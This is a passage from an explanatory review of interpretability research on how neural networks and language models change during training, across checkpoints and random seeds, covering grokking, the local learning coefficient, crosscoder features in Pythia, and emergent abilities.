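Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with constant attention but not in an ordinary one. When they deleted everything in the embeddings except the three main circles, the ordinary network still got every sum right, while the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 91 percent, and to 33 percent with just one circle. An auditor who ran the same ablation on both networks would reach different conclusions about how much a single circle matters.

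Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and ordinary. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the clock and wider networks tended to learn the pizza, with a sharp boundary between the two. These results cover only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34 percent had circular embeddings, and the share was 12 percent or less among those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions unexplained.

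Researchers have also disagreed about what such networks learn when the training setup is the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes one such dispute. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues extended the circle algorithm to other mathematical groups, such as the possible reorderings of a list. They replaced rotations with matrices that the network multiplies together, and proposed that networks learn this algorithm for groups in general. In 2024, Stander and colleagues trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that the networks instead sort elements into sets called cosets. In addition modulo 6, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, because the two numbers in each leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Since the architecture and task were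 the same, the two teams differed mainly in how they interpreted the networks.

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus has no factors like 7 and 13, so the networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the first circle narrows the answer down to 1, 2 and 3. The neighbors of 2 on the second circle are 5 and 6, so that circle narrows it down to 2, 5 and 6, and 2 is the only number in both sets.

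The evidence covers networks with one to four layers, several architectures and many moduli. Replacing neurons with simple waves usually left accuracy at 100 percent, although later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

One could object that any two solutions look alike if described abstractly enough. An auditor who knew only the shared algorithm would expect several circles in a new network, but wouldn't know which frequencies to look for or how badly the network would perform with one circle left.

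Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, answer part of this objection with a more concrete comparison. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape that each group's inputs trace out over all pairs of numbers. A single neuron receives roughly

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂),

where n is the modulus and f is the frequency. If the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the group traces out a flat disc, the shape expected of a pizza. If they vary independently, it traces out a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions here.

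Even the network that Zhong and colleagues published as their example of a clock contained a disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable on this measure. A simple network that added its two input embeddings was also similar, while one that concatenated them formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

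This comparison helps separate the effect of the seed from that of the architecture. With a fixed architecture, a new seed changes the frequencies a network uses and when it groks, but usually not the shape of its first-layer representation. Placing the inputs side by side changes that shape consistently across seeds. Networks with ordinary and constant attention have nearly the same first-layer shapes, but Zhong and colleagues found clear differences in the outputs of individual networks and in their response to ablation. An auditor moving between these two architectures could probably reuse a description of the first layer, but should repeat the ablations.

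### When rounding decides whether a network groks

Two runs with the same seed can also end differently. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) tested whether such tiny differences could determine if a network generalizes.

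Ootani took a small language model (11,856 weights) and trained it further on sums modulo 10. A run counted as grokked if it ever reached 70 percent accuracy on held-out sums. The two runs for each seed had the same starting weights, training examples and batch order, and differed only in how the hardware did the arithmetic.

| Change in hardware | Pairs of runs | Grokked before the change | Grokked after the change | Outcomes that flipped |
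|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor thread to four | 300 | 74 | 81 | 49 |
| Ordinary processor to graphics processor | 100 | 86 | 85 | 19 |

About one outcome in six flipped, but the overall rate hardly changed. With one seed, the best held-out accuracy fell from 80 percent to zero when the number of threads changed. With another, it rose from 25 percent to 100. The number of flips depended somewhat on the 70 percent threshold, especially in the second comparison, but Ootani detected no shift in the average at any of the thresholds tried.

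Small samples misled Ootani three times during the same project. Changing the number of threads seemed to cut the rate of grokking from 95 to 55 percent, and using a graphics processor seemed to cut it from 95 to 45 percent. Both effects disappeared in the larger paired comparisons. A task with four inputs also looked too hard for the network, which never learned it from about 8 percent of the possible inputs but learned it almost perfectly from 40 percent. Ootani calls all three results seed confounds, but the third seems to have more to do with the amount of data than with the seed.

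These runs are not typical of grokking. Training accuracy was never more than a few tenths ahead of held-out accuracy, and both losses stayed near the level of random guessing for a few hundred epochs before falling. That looks more like an ordinary plateau before fitting than long memorization. All five of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained generalized, so the seed affected only the timing. Rounding errors may matter mainly when the data and settings make either outcome possible. Ootani leaves open whether larger models are as sensitive.

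A flipped outcome would change an interpretability researcher's main finding, because the same code and seed could produce a network that computes sums on one machine and one that mostly memorizes them on another. Looking for the textbook circle in the embeddings would not tell the two apart. Ootani trained 42 networks for each of two moduli and found that the embeddings of networks that generalized were no more concentrated on a few frequencies than those of networks that memorized. The outputs of the successful networks followed a more regular wave pattern, but Ootani points out that any network that adds correctly would show this almost by definition.

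## What tools find at successive checkpoints of a language model

A language model learns many things at once from natural text, and researchers have no known solution to compare a tool's findings with, as they do for modular addition. They can still apply one tool to many checkpoints of a single training run and check whether its findings change at the same time as the loss.

### Attention to grammar in BERT

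In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three seeds and examined successive checkpoints. BERT learns by filling in words hidden from a text, and once it is trained, some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and the noun it modifies in "ugly nests". The team measured how often the best head for each kind of relation picked out the right word.

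In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The heads' score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammatical ability jumped later in the drop, as measured by BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one. A researcher examining a checkpoint between the two jumps would have found heads that track grammar in a model that still handled difficult grammar badly.

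The heads' scores did not correlate with grammatical ability across seeds, so comparing finished runs would not have revealed the connection between them. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. When they penalized attention to grammatical partners from start to finish, the heads did not specialize and the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. The penalty also stops heads from using those words for any other purpose, so some of the damage may have been unrelated to grammar.

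The grammar heads also competed with an alternative strategy, to which Chen and colleagues attribute a sharp drop in the loss that began at about 6,000 steps under the penalty. When they applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model was better at step 100,000 than one trained normally, although longer training removed the advantage. Keeping the penalty on until after the alternative strategy had appeared did lasting damage and blocked the grammar heads. Rewarding attention to grammatical partners helped at first but hurt later. An ablation of the finished model could not have shown any of this, because it tests only what the model needs after training.

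### The local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues knew which structure to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead used a general measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), to divide training into stages, and then looked for what had changed in each stage.

The LLC is higher when the loss constrains the weights more tightly. Near a minimum, some set of weight settings has a loss within a small amount ε of the minimum's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. For a single weight w with loss w², the set has width 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter and λ is ¼. An ordinary bowl in two dimensions has λ = 1, but the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)² has only λ = ½ at (1, 1), because the weights can move along the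 curve ab = 1 without changing the loss.

To estimate the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues moved the weights randomly near a checkpoint, with a penalty for straying from it, and measured the average rise in loss. The LLC is strictly defined only at minima of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint is not a minimum. They found that the estimates were still stable if the penalty was strong enough.

Placing a boundary wherever the local learning coefficient (LLC) curve briefly went flat divided the training of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then learned longer common phrases. In the third stage it formed heads that attend to the previous token, and in the fourth it formed induction heads, which completed the induction circuit.

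The second model, with about 50,000 weights, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first made the best prediction possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialized in the kind of input it had trained on. The test loss is a poor guide to this specialization because it is computed on that same kind of input, so it doesn't measure how much worse the model gets on other kinds. Standard measures of the loss's curvature did not reveal the stage boundaries in this model either.

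The boundaries come from one run of each model, though Hoogland and colleagues report similar divisions in runs with other seeds. The LLC shows that something has changed but not what, so the team needed separate measurements to find the heads. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence for the LLC comes mostly from matching its changes to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

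Barez and colleagues also describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that estimates the coefficient for one attention head at a time. In a two-layer model, heads of the same type had similar curves during training. The curves helped the researchers find a previously undescribed type of circuit, for common token sequences with gaps in them. In this case, a head's history gave information about its function in the finished model.

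### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Features are hard to match across separately trained SAEs, because feature 500 in one checkpoint's dictionary is unrelated to feature 500 in another's. SAE-Track, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2024, starts each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one. According to Barez and colleagues, it showed that features developed from noisy activations into coherent ones, and that their directions kept drifting after their meaning had settled. The method could exaggerate continuity, since an SAE that starts from old features has some tendency to keep them.

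A crosscoder avoids the problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations that successive checkpoints produce for the same token, the crosscoder computes one shared list of feature activations f and reconstructs each checkpoint from it:

f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b) and aₜ ≈ Dₜf + cₜ.

Here σ sets weak activations to zero. Each column of Dₜ is the direction of one feature at checkpoint t. Training penalizes long columns, so a feature's column shrinks to almost nothing at any checkpoint the feature doesn't help reconstruct. The column's length therefore shows how the feature strengthens and weakens across checkpoints.

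Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, and usually lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those involved in induction appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Some features reached full strength slowly, while others appeared abruptly.

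The features' directions changed even more than their strengths. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. After that they turned slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from shortly after the change. A direction found at step 512 would therefore probably not work at step 5,000, even if the feature itself had survived.

The length of a column measures how well a feature's firing pattern helps reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, so it is better evidence of what is decodable than of what the model uses. Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict each feature's firing at each checkpoint, and the probes' errors tended to be lower where columns were longer (the correlation averaged −0.87). In ablations on three tasks, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt performance at checkpoints across training, and keeping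 only a few tens was enough to restore it.

One task was to choose the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between noun and verb. Three of these later features were each the most important at different checkpoints, so the effect of ablating any of them would depend on the checkpoint. Barez and colleagues cite similar findings that the attention heads that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, and that some induction heads later become heads that carry a summary of the task.

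*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and measured how a feature's causal effect was divided among them. One feature, which responds to "man" as part of a word, had 52 percent of its effect at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 1 percent at 4 billion, and 46 percent at 286 billion. Someone who compared only the first two would have concluded that the model had discarded the feature. Features also kept changing after accuracy stopped improving. Some that had detected particular tokens came to detect whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs.

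### Readable before the output shows it

*Learning to Read Out* fitted crosscoders to a model's readout weights instead of its activations. The readout is the matrix that produces the model's token scores, with one row per token. The study used 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and from OLMo-2 7B. In Pythia, several measures of change peaked together between steps 512 and 1,600, and 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries identified that window. The best window for OLMo-2, steps 9,000 to 28,000, was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

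A dictionary fitted to the final readout of Pythia-160M failed on the early readouts, but these still had structure of their own. New SAEs fitted to each checkpoint explained 73 to 82 percent of the variance, though they needed many more active features than a shared dictionary of the same size. Probes on the rows could also decode word categories, such as names of animals, very early in training. They scored no better than chance at the start, but could decode all 35 categories by step 1,000.

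Probes could often read information from the activations before the model's output reflected it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model produced the right verb only about half the time. Two controls, a probe given only the prompt's tokens and one fitted to random numbers, stayed near chance. The same gap appeared with carries in small transformers, but here the loss was falling quickly.

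Part of the delay came from the readout. In Pythia-1B, applying the readout from step 1,000 to the activations from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (natural-log units), which makes the geometric average probability of the correct token about 4.5 times as high. But no intermediate readout could recover subject number from the activations of Pythia-6.9B at step 512, so for that task the activations had to change as well.

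The timing also depended on the readout's learning rate. Four small models, with 31 million weights each, started from the same weights and saw the same data. Multiplying this rate by 16 moved the typical peak of the readout's features from step 128 to step 32 and made the output agree with the probes sooner, but final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of one another. There was only one run per setting. If the effect holds for larger models, researchers can infer little about the finished model from the step at which an ability first appears in the output.

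The choice of checkpoints can change the findings too. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 percent of features peaked early and then faded. When the researchers refitted the dictionary to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 percent. The proportions also varied with the dictionary's size and sparsity, but the window of greatest change hardly moved.

### Features that last

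Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features have life history. And we should care* that a feature's past helps show how important it is. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint they fitted a separate SAE to each of four layers, then matched features between consecutive checkpoints if the features fired on similar tokens. They called a feature a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

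This left 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, 73 percent of the carriers in the smaller model and 59 percent of those in the larger were already present, though the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats (it ended near 2.9). About a third had been weakly active in the random starting weights.

The definition of a carrier partly explains this. A feature that appears after step 40,000 cannot be present at the required four checkpoints, so every carrier has to form fairly early. Stecher and colleagues also report that when they required all six checkpoints, all 37 remaining carriers in the smaller model were present by step 1,000. The stricter requirement guarantees this result, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

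The number of new features, weighted by how often they fire, is better evidence of large changes early in training. In Pythia-160M, this weighted total was about eight times as high in the first 1,000 steps as in the next 9,000.

Stecher and colleagues then removed whole groups of features at once, across all four layers of the finished models. They used non-persistent roots and leaves as comparison groups. A root is a feature whose firing covers that of at least ten others, and it is non-persistent if they could not follow it through four checkpoints. A leaf is a feature that covers no other. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

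| Group removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Carriers mattered most in both models, but only the comparison with non-persistent roots isolates the effect of persistence. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap. The difference could still be real, and an interval for the difference itself, measured on the same passages of text, would be a better test. In Pythia-410M, the two groups are clearly separated. However, removing leaves from that model harmed performance more than removing non-persistent roots, so covering many other features did not by itself make a feature important. The paper's headline ratio for Pythia-160M, in which carriers matter about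 91 times as much as leaves, means little because the harm from removing leaves is indistinguishable from zero.

In Pythia-160M, most of the increase in loss came from removing carriers that don't match a recognizable concept. Removing the 19 carriers with unclear labels, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and discourse markers, raised it by 0.001 nats.

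Stecher and colleagues say that a single snapshot is not enough to distinguish these early, lasting features from later ones that look similar. As evidence, they report that removing features one at a time gave similar results for broad and narrow features. But removing features together did separate the groups, and that test used only the finished model. They relied on the training history to choose the groups, but did not show that measurements from the final checkpoint would fail to pick out the same features.

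There is some reason to think such measurements might work. A simple classifier based on firing patterns at step 1,000 ranked a future carrier above a non-carrier about four times in five. It relied mainly on how broadly a feature fired, which is just as easy to measure at the end of training. The classifier was weak as an early warning, since only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M became carriers.

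Persistence might also partly reflect the tool. Two SAEs fitted to the same checkpoint disagree about many features, so a feature that SAEs recover reliably is more likely to appear in all six separate fits. To separate the two explanations, researchers could select features that recur across repeated fits to the final checkpoint and test whether removing them harms the model's performance as much as removing the persistent features does.

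In the study, carriers fired on largely the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final SAEs raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. A label based on what activates a feature may therefore stay valid for much more of training than a direction used for steering or ablation.

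### A layer that changed while the loss did not

Layer 11, the last of the four Pythia-160M layers, contributed no carriers. The number of active SAE features there fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's validation loss fell steadily. An SAE audit of this layer would therefore have given very different results at the two checkpoints. By the end of training, about 37 features were firing on every token.

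Stecher and colleagues checked whether the SAE was simply undertrained, but ten times as much training gave only 38 active features instead of 37. Measurements without an SAE confirmed that the layer had changed. Its largest activation fell from 108 to 15, and the effective number of directions in its activations fell from 84 to 28, then to 13 at the end. The last layer studied in Pythia-410M showed no such collapse.

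This study has no checkpoints between steps 80,000 and 120,000, so the collapse could have been sudden or spread over those 40,000 steps. Judging by its loss, the model retained whatever the old features had represented. The layer had come to concentrate its activity in the directions that the readout uses, and an SAE with 32 active features per token described that activity poorly. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average.

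Individual checkpoints can be unusual as well. *Learning to Read Out* describes an anomaly at step 116,000 of Pythia-1B. A blend of the readouts from steps 102,000 and 116,000 explained only 36 percent of the variance in the readout from step 113,000. Checking a finding at a few neighboring checkpoints would guard against drawing conclusions from an unusual one.

### Sharp totals and gradual parts

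A sudden change in a model's performance does not imply that any component changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with induction heads. In models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, as in-context learning improved sharply. But in controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in 2024, many heads developed induction behavior gradually. Their contributions were largely additive, and only the total changed sharply.

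Suppose ten heads each raise the score of the right answer relative to a wrong one, and each head's contribution grows steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. If the wrong answer starts 5 ahead, the right answer's margin m rises steadily from −5 to 5. But the probability of the right answer, 1/(1 + e^(−m)), rises from 1 to 12 percent in the first 3,000 steps and from 12 to 88 percent in the next 4,000.

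Ablation can misrepresent how a head's importance changes during training. At step 5,000, removing one head lowers the probability from 50 to 38 percent. At step 10,000, the head contributes twice as much to the margin, yet removing it lowers the probability only from 99 to 98 percent. A researcher who measured probabilities would conclude that the head had become almost irrelevant, while one who measured the margin would correctly find that its effect had grown.

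A model's total loss can also decline smoothly while the model learns abruptly. This would happen if it learned thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at different times. Barez and colleagues describe a theory of this kind by Michaud and colleagues (2023), and the same thing happens in linear networks with many closely spaced modes. Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on a million separate tokens and found sudden rises and falls for some of them. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that two neighboring checkpoints work in the same way.

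It therefore helps to measure single features, heads or examples as well as the total. Ge and colleagues did this and found both gradual and abrupt features, so neither pattern describes the whole model.

### Which of these changes could be saddle escapes

None of these studies reports directly testing whether the model was near a saddle. Barez and colleagues say nobody has fully established a link between specializing heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics in realistic transformers.

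The most suggestive evidence comes from early in training. Ge and colleagues found that both Pythia models quickly learned how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. The loss came close to the best value possible with those statistics alone, and most features formed only afterwards. The small language model trained by Hoogland and colleagues also learned pairs of tokens first. Predicting a token from the one before it requires no attention, so a large transformer at this stage behaves much like a smaller network, as the theory of Zhang and colleagues predicts near a saddle. A simple test of this comparison would be to remove the attention heads at that checkpoint. If the loss hardly changed, the comparison would be much stronger.

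BERT's grammar heads fit the theory more loosely. Attention heads start out interchangeable, and some took on separate roles within a short window as the loss fell. But Chen and colleagues did not show that, beforehand, the heads had duplicated one another or the model had stayed near a saddle.

It is also unclear whether the LLC stages reflect saddle escapes. If each transition added effective units, the LLC should generally rise, but Hoogland and colleagues found stages in which it fell. Their method also draws on a theory of Bayesian learning in which the preferred solution shifts from one minimum to another as data accumulate, which doesn't require a saddle.

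The other findings show only that change was uneven. Features can change direction sharply around step 1,000, while the loss is falling fast, and the readout can reorganize at a time that depends on its learning rate. The collapse in layer 11 of Pythia-160M looks least like the escapes in linear networks, because each escape adds a direction and this layer lost most of its directions.

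## What changes when a language model is trained again with another seed

Most studies of successive checkpoints follow a single run, so they can't show whether a change at step 1,000 is typical of the training recipe or peculiar to one seed. Van der Wal and colleagues trained PolyPythias so that researchers could compare seeds. Including the original Pythia models, the suite has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

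### Similar progress, different answers

Nearly all runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven properties of language, including part of speech, grammatical relations and sentiment. At every size, the probes' scores began to rise around step 1,000, and most had levelled off by step 10,000, with little variation between seeds. Part of speech therefore becomes decodable at about the same step in all of these runs.

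The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with the original run on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models first settled on the same wrong answers. From step 10,000 on, it stayed near 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, 0.5 means two runs give the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

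*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities from five of the runs at each model size. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs' predictions became much more alike, as all the runs learned how often each token occurs. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions diverged sharply, although loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. For rare tokens, the predictions differed more at the end of training than before it began.

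The runs therefore diverged as they began to use context, and around when most crosscoder features in Pythia formed and changed direction. Two seeds that disagree more at step 1,000 than at step 256 may both be training normally. The learning rate was still rising for most of this period, which Fehlauer and colleagues warn may have affected the pattern.

### Two outliers

Of the fifty runs, only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model stood out in accuracy. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, and their performance dropped sharply.

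Van der Wal and colleagues traced the problem in the weights. For each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and the spread of the singular values in the weight matrices. They then fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. The healthy runs passed through the states in order. The outliers entered the third state early, jumped to the fifth without ever entering the fourth, and then fell back to an earlier one. Their singular values became more spread out than those of the other runs, then much less spread out as their performance dropped.

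The outliers' layers therefore probably processed their inputs differently. But Van der Wal and colleagues averaged their probe scores over seeds, so the scores don't show whether the outliers also represented language differently.

The weights diverged from their usual path long before accuracy fell, but this was of little use as an early warning because predicting a run's final accuracy from its sequence of states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

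### Why an average can describe no run at all

Runs with similar loss can differ much more on tasks unlike their training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many networks that differed only in their seeds and found that the networks' scores often fell into two groups.

| Task | Runs per setting | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
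| Counting through 60 numbers after training on up to 30 | 250 | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Moves the first auxiliary verb | Moves the main auxiliary verb |
| MMLU, a set of exam questions | 80 | Rarely gives a valid answer | Scores at or above chance |

On the addition task, every run failed at the smallest sizes. The runs split into successful and failed groups once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one size. Someone who trained only one network per size could therefore mistake a gradual change in the odds of success for a sudden new ability.

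In the question task, the training examples fit both the correct rule, which is to move the main auxiliary, and an incorrect rule, which is to move the first auxiliary. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, a network has to move "will". A network that follows the incorrect rule produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" When Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer networks on data that favored the correct rule, most scored 100 percent on sentences like this and some scored zero. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent.

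If seven of ten six-layer runs scored 100 percent and three scored zero, their average would also be 70 percent. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that each network applies the correct rule inconsistently, which is true of the three-layer runs but of none of the six-layer ones. An interpretability researcher who studied one six-layer run would probably find a mechanism for one rule or the other, but could not infer from it which rule a network trained with another seed would learn.

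Averages can also misrepresent the effect of network width. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks became wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a change in how many runs succeeded.

The groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring, where one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong, doesn't seem to explain them. The ordinary training losses of the MMLU networks formed a single smooth peak, so a researcher could not have used them to tell which group a run belonged to.

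The MMLU result is weaker evidence about training from scratch because Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 language models. They reset only the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10 percent exam questions, runs of the half-billion-weight model split into two groups, while all runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around chance or better. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

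### Finding the moment an ability appears

Zhao and colleagues compared finished networks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the ten Pythia runs at each size to study when an ability appears and what changes inside the model at that point.

Each main test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one test, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to predict. An ability counted as present if the model ranked the correct token first.

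Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the first checkpoint with the ability in each run that passed at the end of training. They tested the middle checkpoint, kept the half of training that had to contain the change, and repeated this until two neighboring checkpoints remained. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which they checked. It would fail for in-context learning in small transformers, which can appear and later fade.

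All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million weights learned to repeat the string, but some smaller runs never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different steps, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. The pattern was similar for completing a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something. Many runs lacked this last ability even at about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

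### Patching attention from the next checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is how much each token attended to every earlier one. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint but replaced one head's pattern with its later version. They didn't change any weights, including those that determine what a head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

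They did this for each head separately and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They discarded heads that had only shifted attention to the first token, because attention to that token is common and reveals little about the task. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together.

Replacing the attention patterns recovered most of the difference in probability between the two checkpoints, though Baherwani and colleagues show this in graphs and give no percentage. Replacing fewer patterns recovered less, so no single head accounted for the ability. For repeating a string, one important head attended to the previous token and another found the number to copy, much as in an induction circuit.

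The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the right attention patterns but did not yet produce them. Ablating it would have revealed little, as on the plateaus of small transformers. Patching from the next checkpoint showed how close it was, but this is only possible once that checkpoint exists. After the first thousand steps, Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks.

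The results also depend on the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the analysis with several strings in the seven 410-million-weight runs that could complete all of them. On average, two different strings shared 6 of their 16 most effective heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The overlap was 10 heads in the original run but only 2 in another. The remaining three of the ten runs failed at least one string, although they had passed the main test, so whether a run counts as having learned to repeat strings depends somewhat on the test.

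### Learning the same parts in different orders

No one knows the ideal attention pattern for natural text, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task where the correct pattern is known. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on three particular input bits and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1. These dependencies form a matrix with one row for each output bit.

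The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned a row. At one drop, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly came to focus on the inputs for a single output bit. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias towards the correct inputs from the start, the network learned almost at once, so the plateaus came from the difficulty of finding where to attend. Gopalani and Hu had found the same in their addition task.

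Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Every row involves three inputs, so small random differences between heads probably decide the order, as Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts for equally strong patterns.

Two runs can therefore have the same loss halfway through training but different circuits. If each has learned 8 of the 16 rows, and the orders in which they learn the rows are unrelated, they will have about 4 learned rows in common. Ablating the heads for a given row could ruin that row's output in one run and do nothing in the other, but this difference would disappear if both runs eventually learned every row.

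### Comparing runs by stage

A mechanism that is missing at a given training step may form later or never. For example, one run of a model might learn to repeat strings at step 4,000, a second run at step 9,000, and a third not at all. At step 6,000, ablation would reveal the relevant heads only in the first run, and the other two would look alike.

Researchers can distinguish a delay from a different way of doing the task by comparing the runs at the same stage. They pick an event, such as the first correct answer on a fixed test, and compare checkpoints at the same distance from it. Here, they would compare the first run at step 6,000 with the second at step 11,000. If the ablations give similar results at those checkpoints, the second run was just late. If the results still differ, the two runs may be doing the task in different ways. The third run has no such event, so it has no matching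 checkpoint.

Baherwani and colleagues chose checkpoints for patching around each run's own moment of emergence. The states that van der Wal and colleagues fitted to the weights offer a way to align whole networks. For the 160-million-weight model, the second change of state came at about step 18,000 and varied by only 800 steps across seeds, so comparing runs by step works nearly as well as comparing them by state. For the 410-million-weight model, the first three changes each varied by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two outliers. Those outliers never reached the fourth state, so they followed a different path, not just a slower one. But nobody has connected these states to particular circuits, so two runs in the same state may not contain the same mechanisms.

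*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) trained a small language model with four different seeds, using the same method as Hoogland and colleagues, and compared the results. The large-scale structure was very similar across seeds, and the stage boundaries differed only slightly. The paper compared the seeds at the same training steps, so some of the remaining differences, which it doesn't explain, may be differences in timing.

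When runs learn several mechanisms in different orders, aligning them on the stage when one appears can misalign another, so a researcher may need a separate alignment for each. If two aligned checkpoints come from different training steps, the later one has also seen more data and usually trained at a different learning rate. The event used for alignment should be different from the finding under study, because aligning runs by when a head forms makes its formation time match across them. A run that lacks an ability at its last checkpoint might have learned it with more training.

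### What "the same mechanism" can mean

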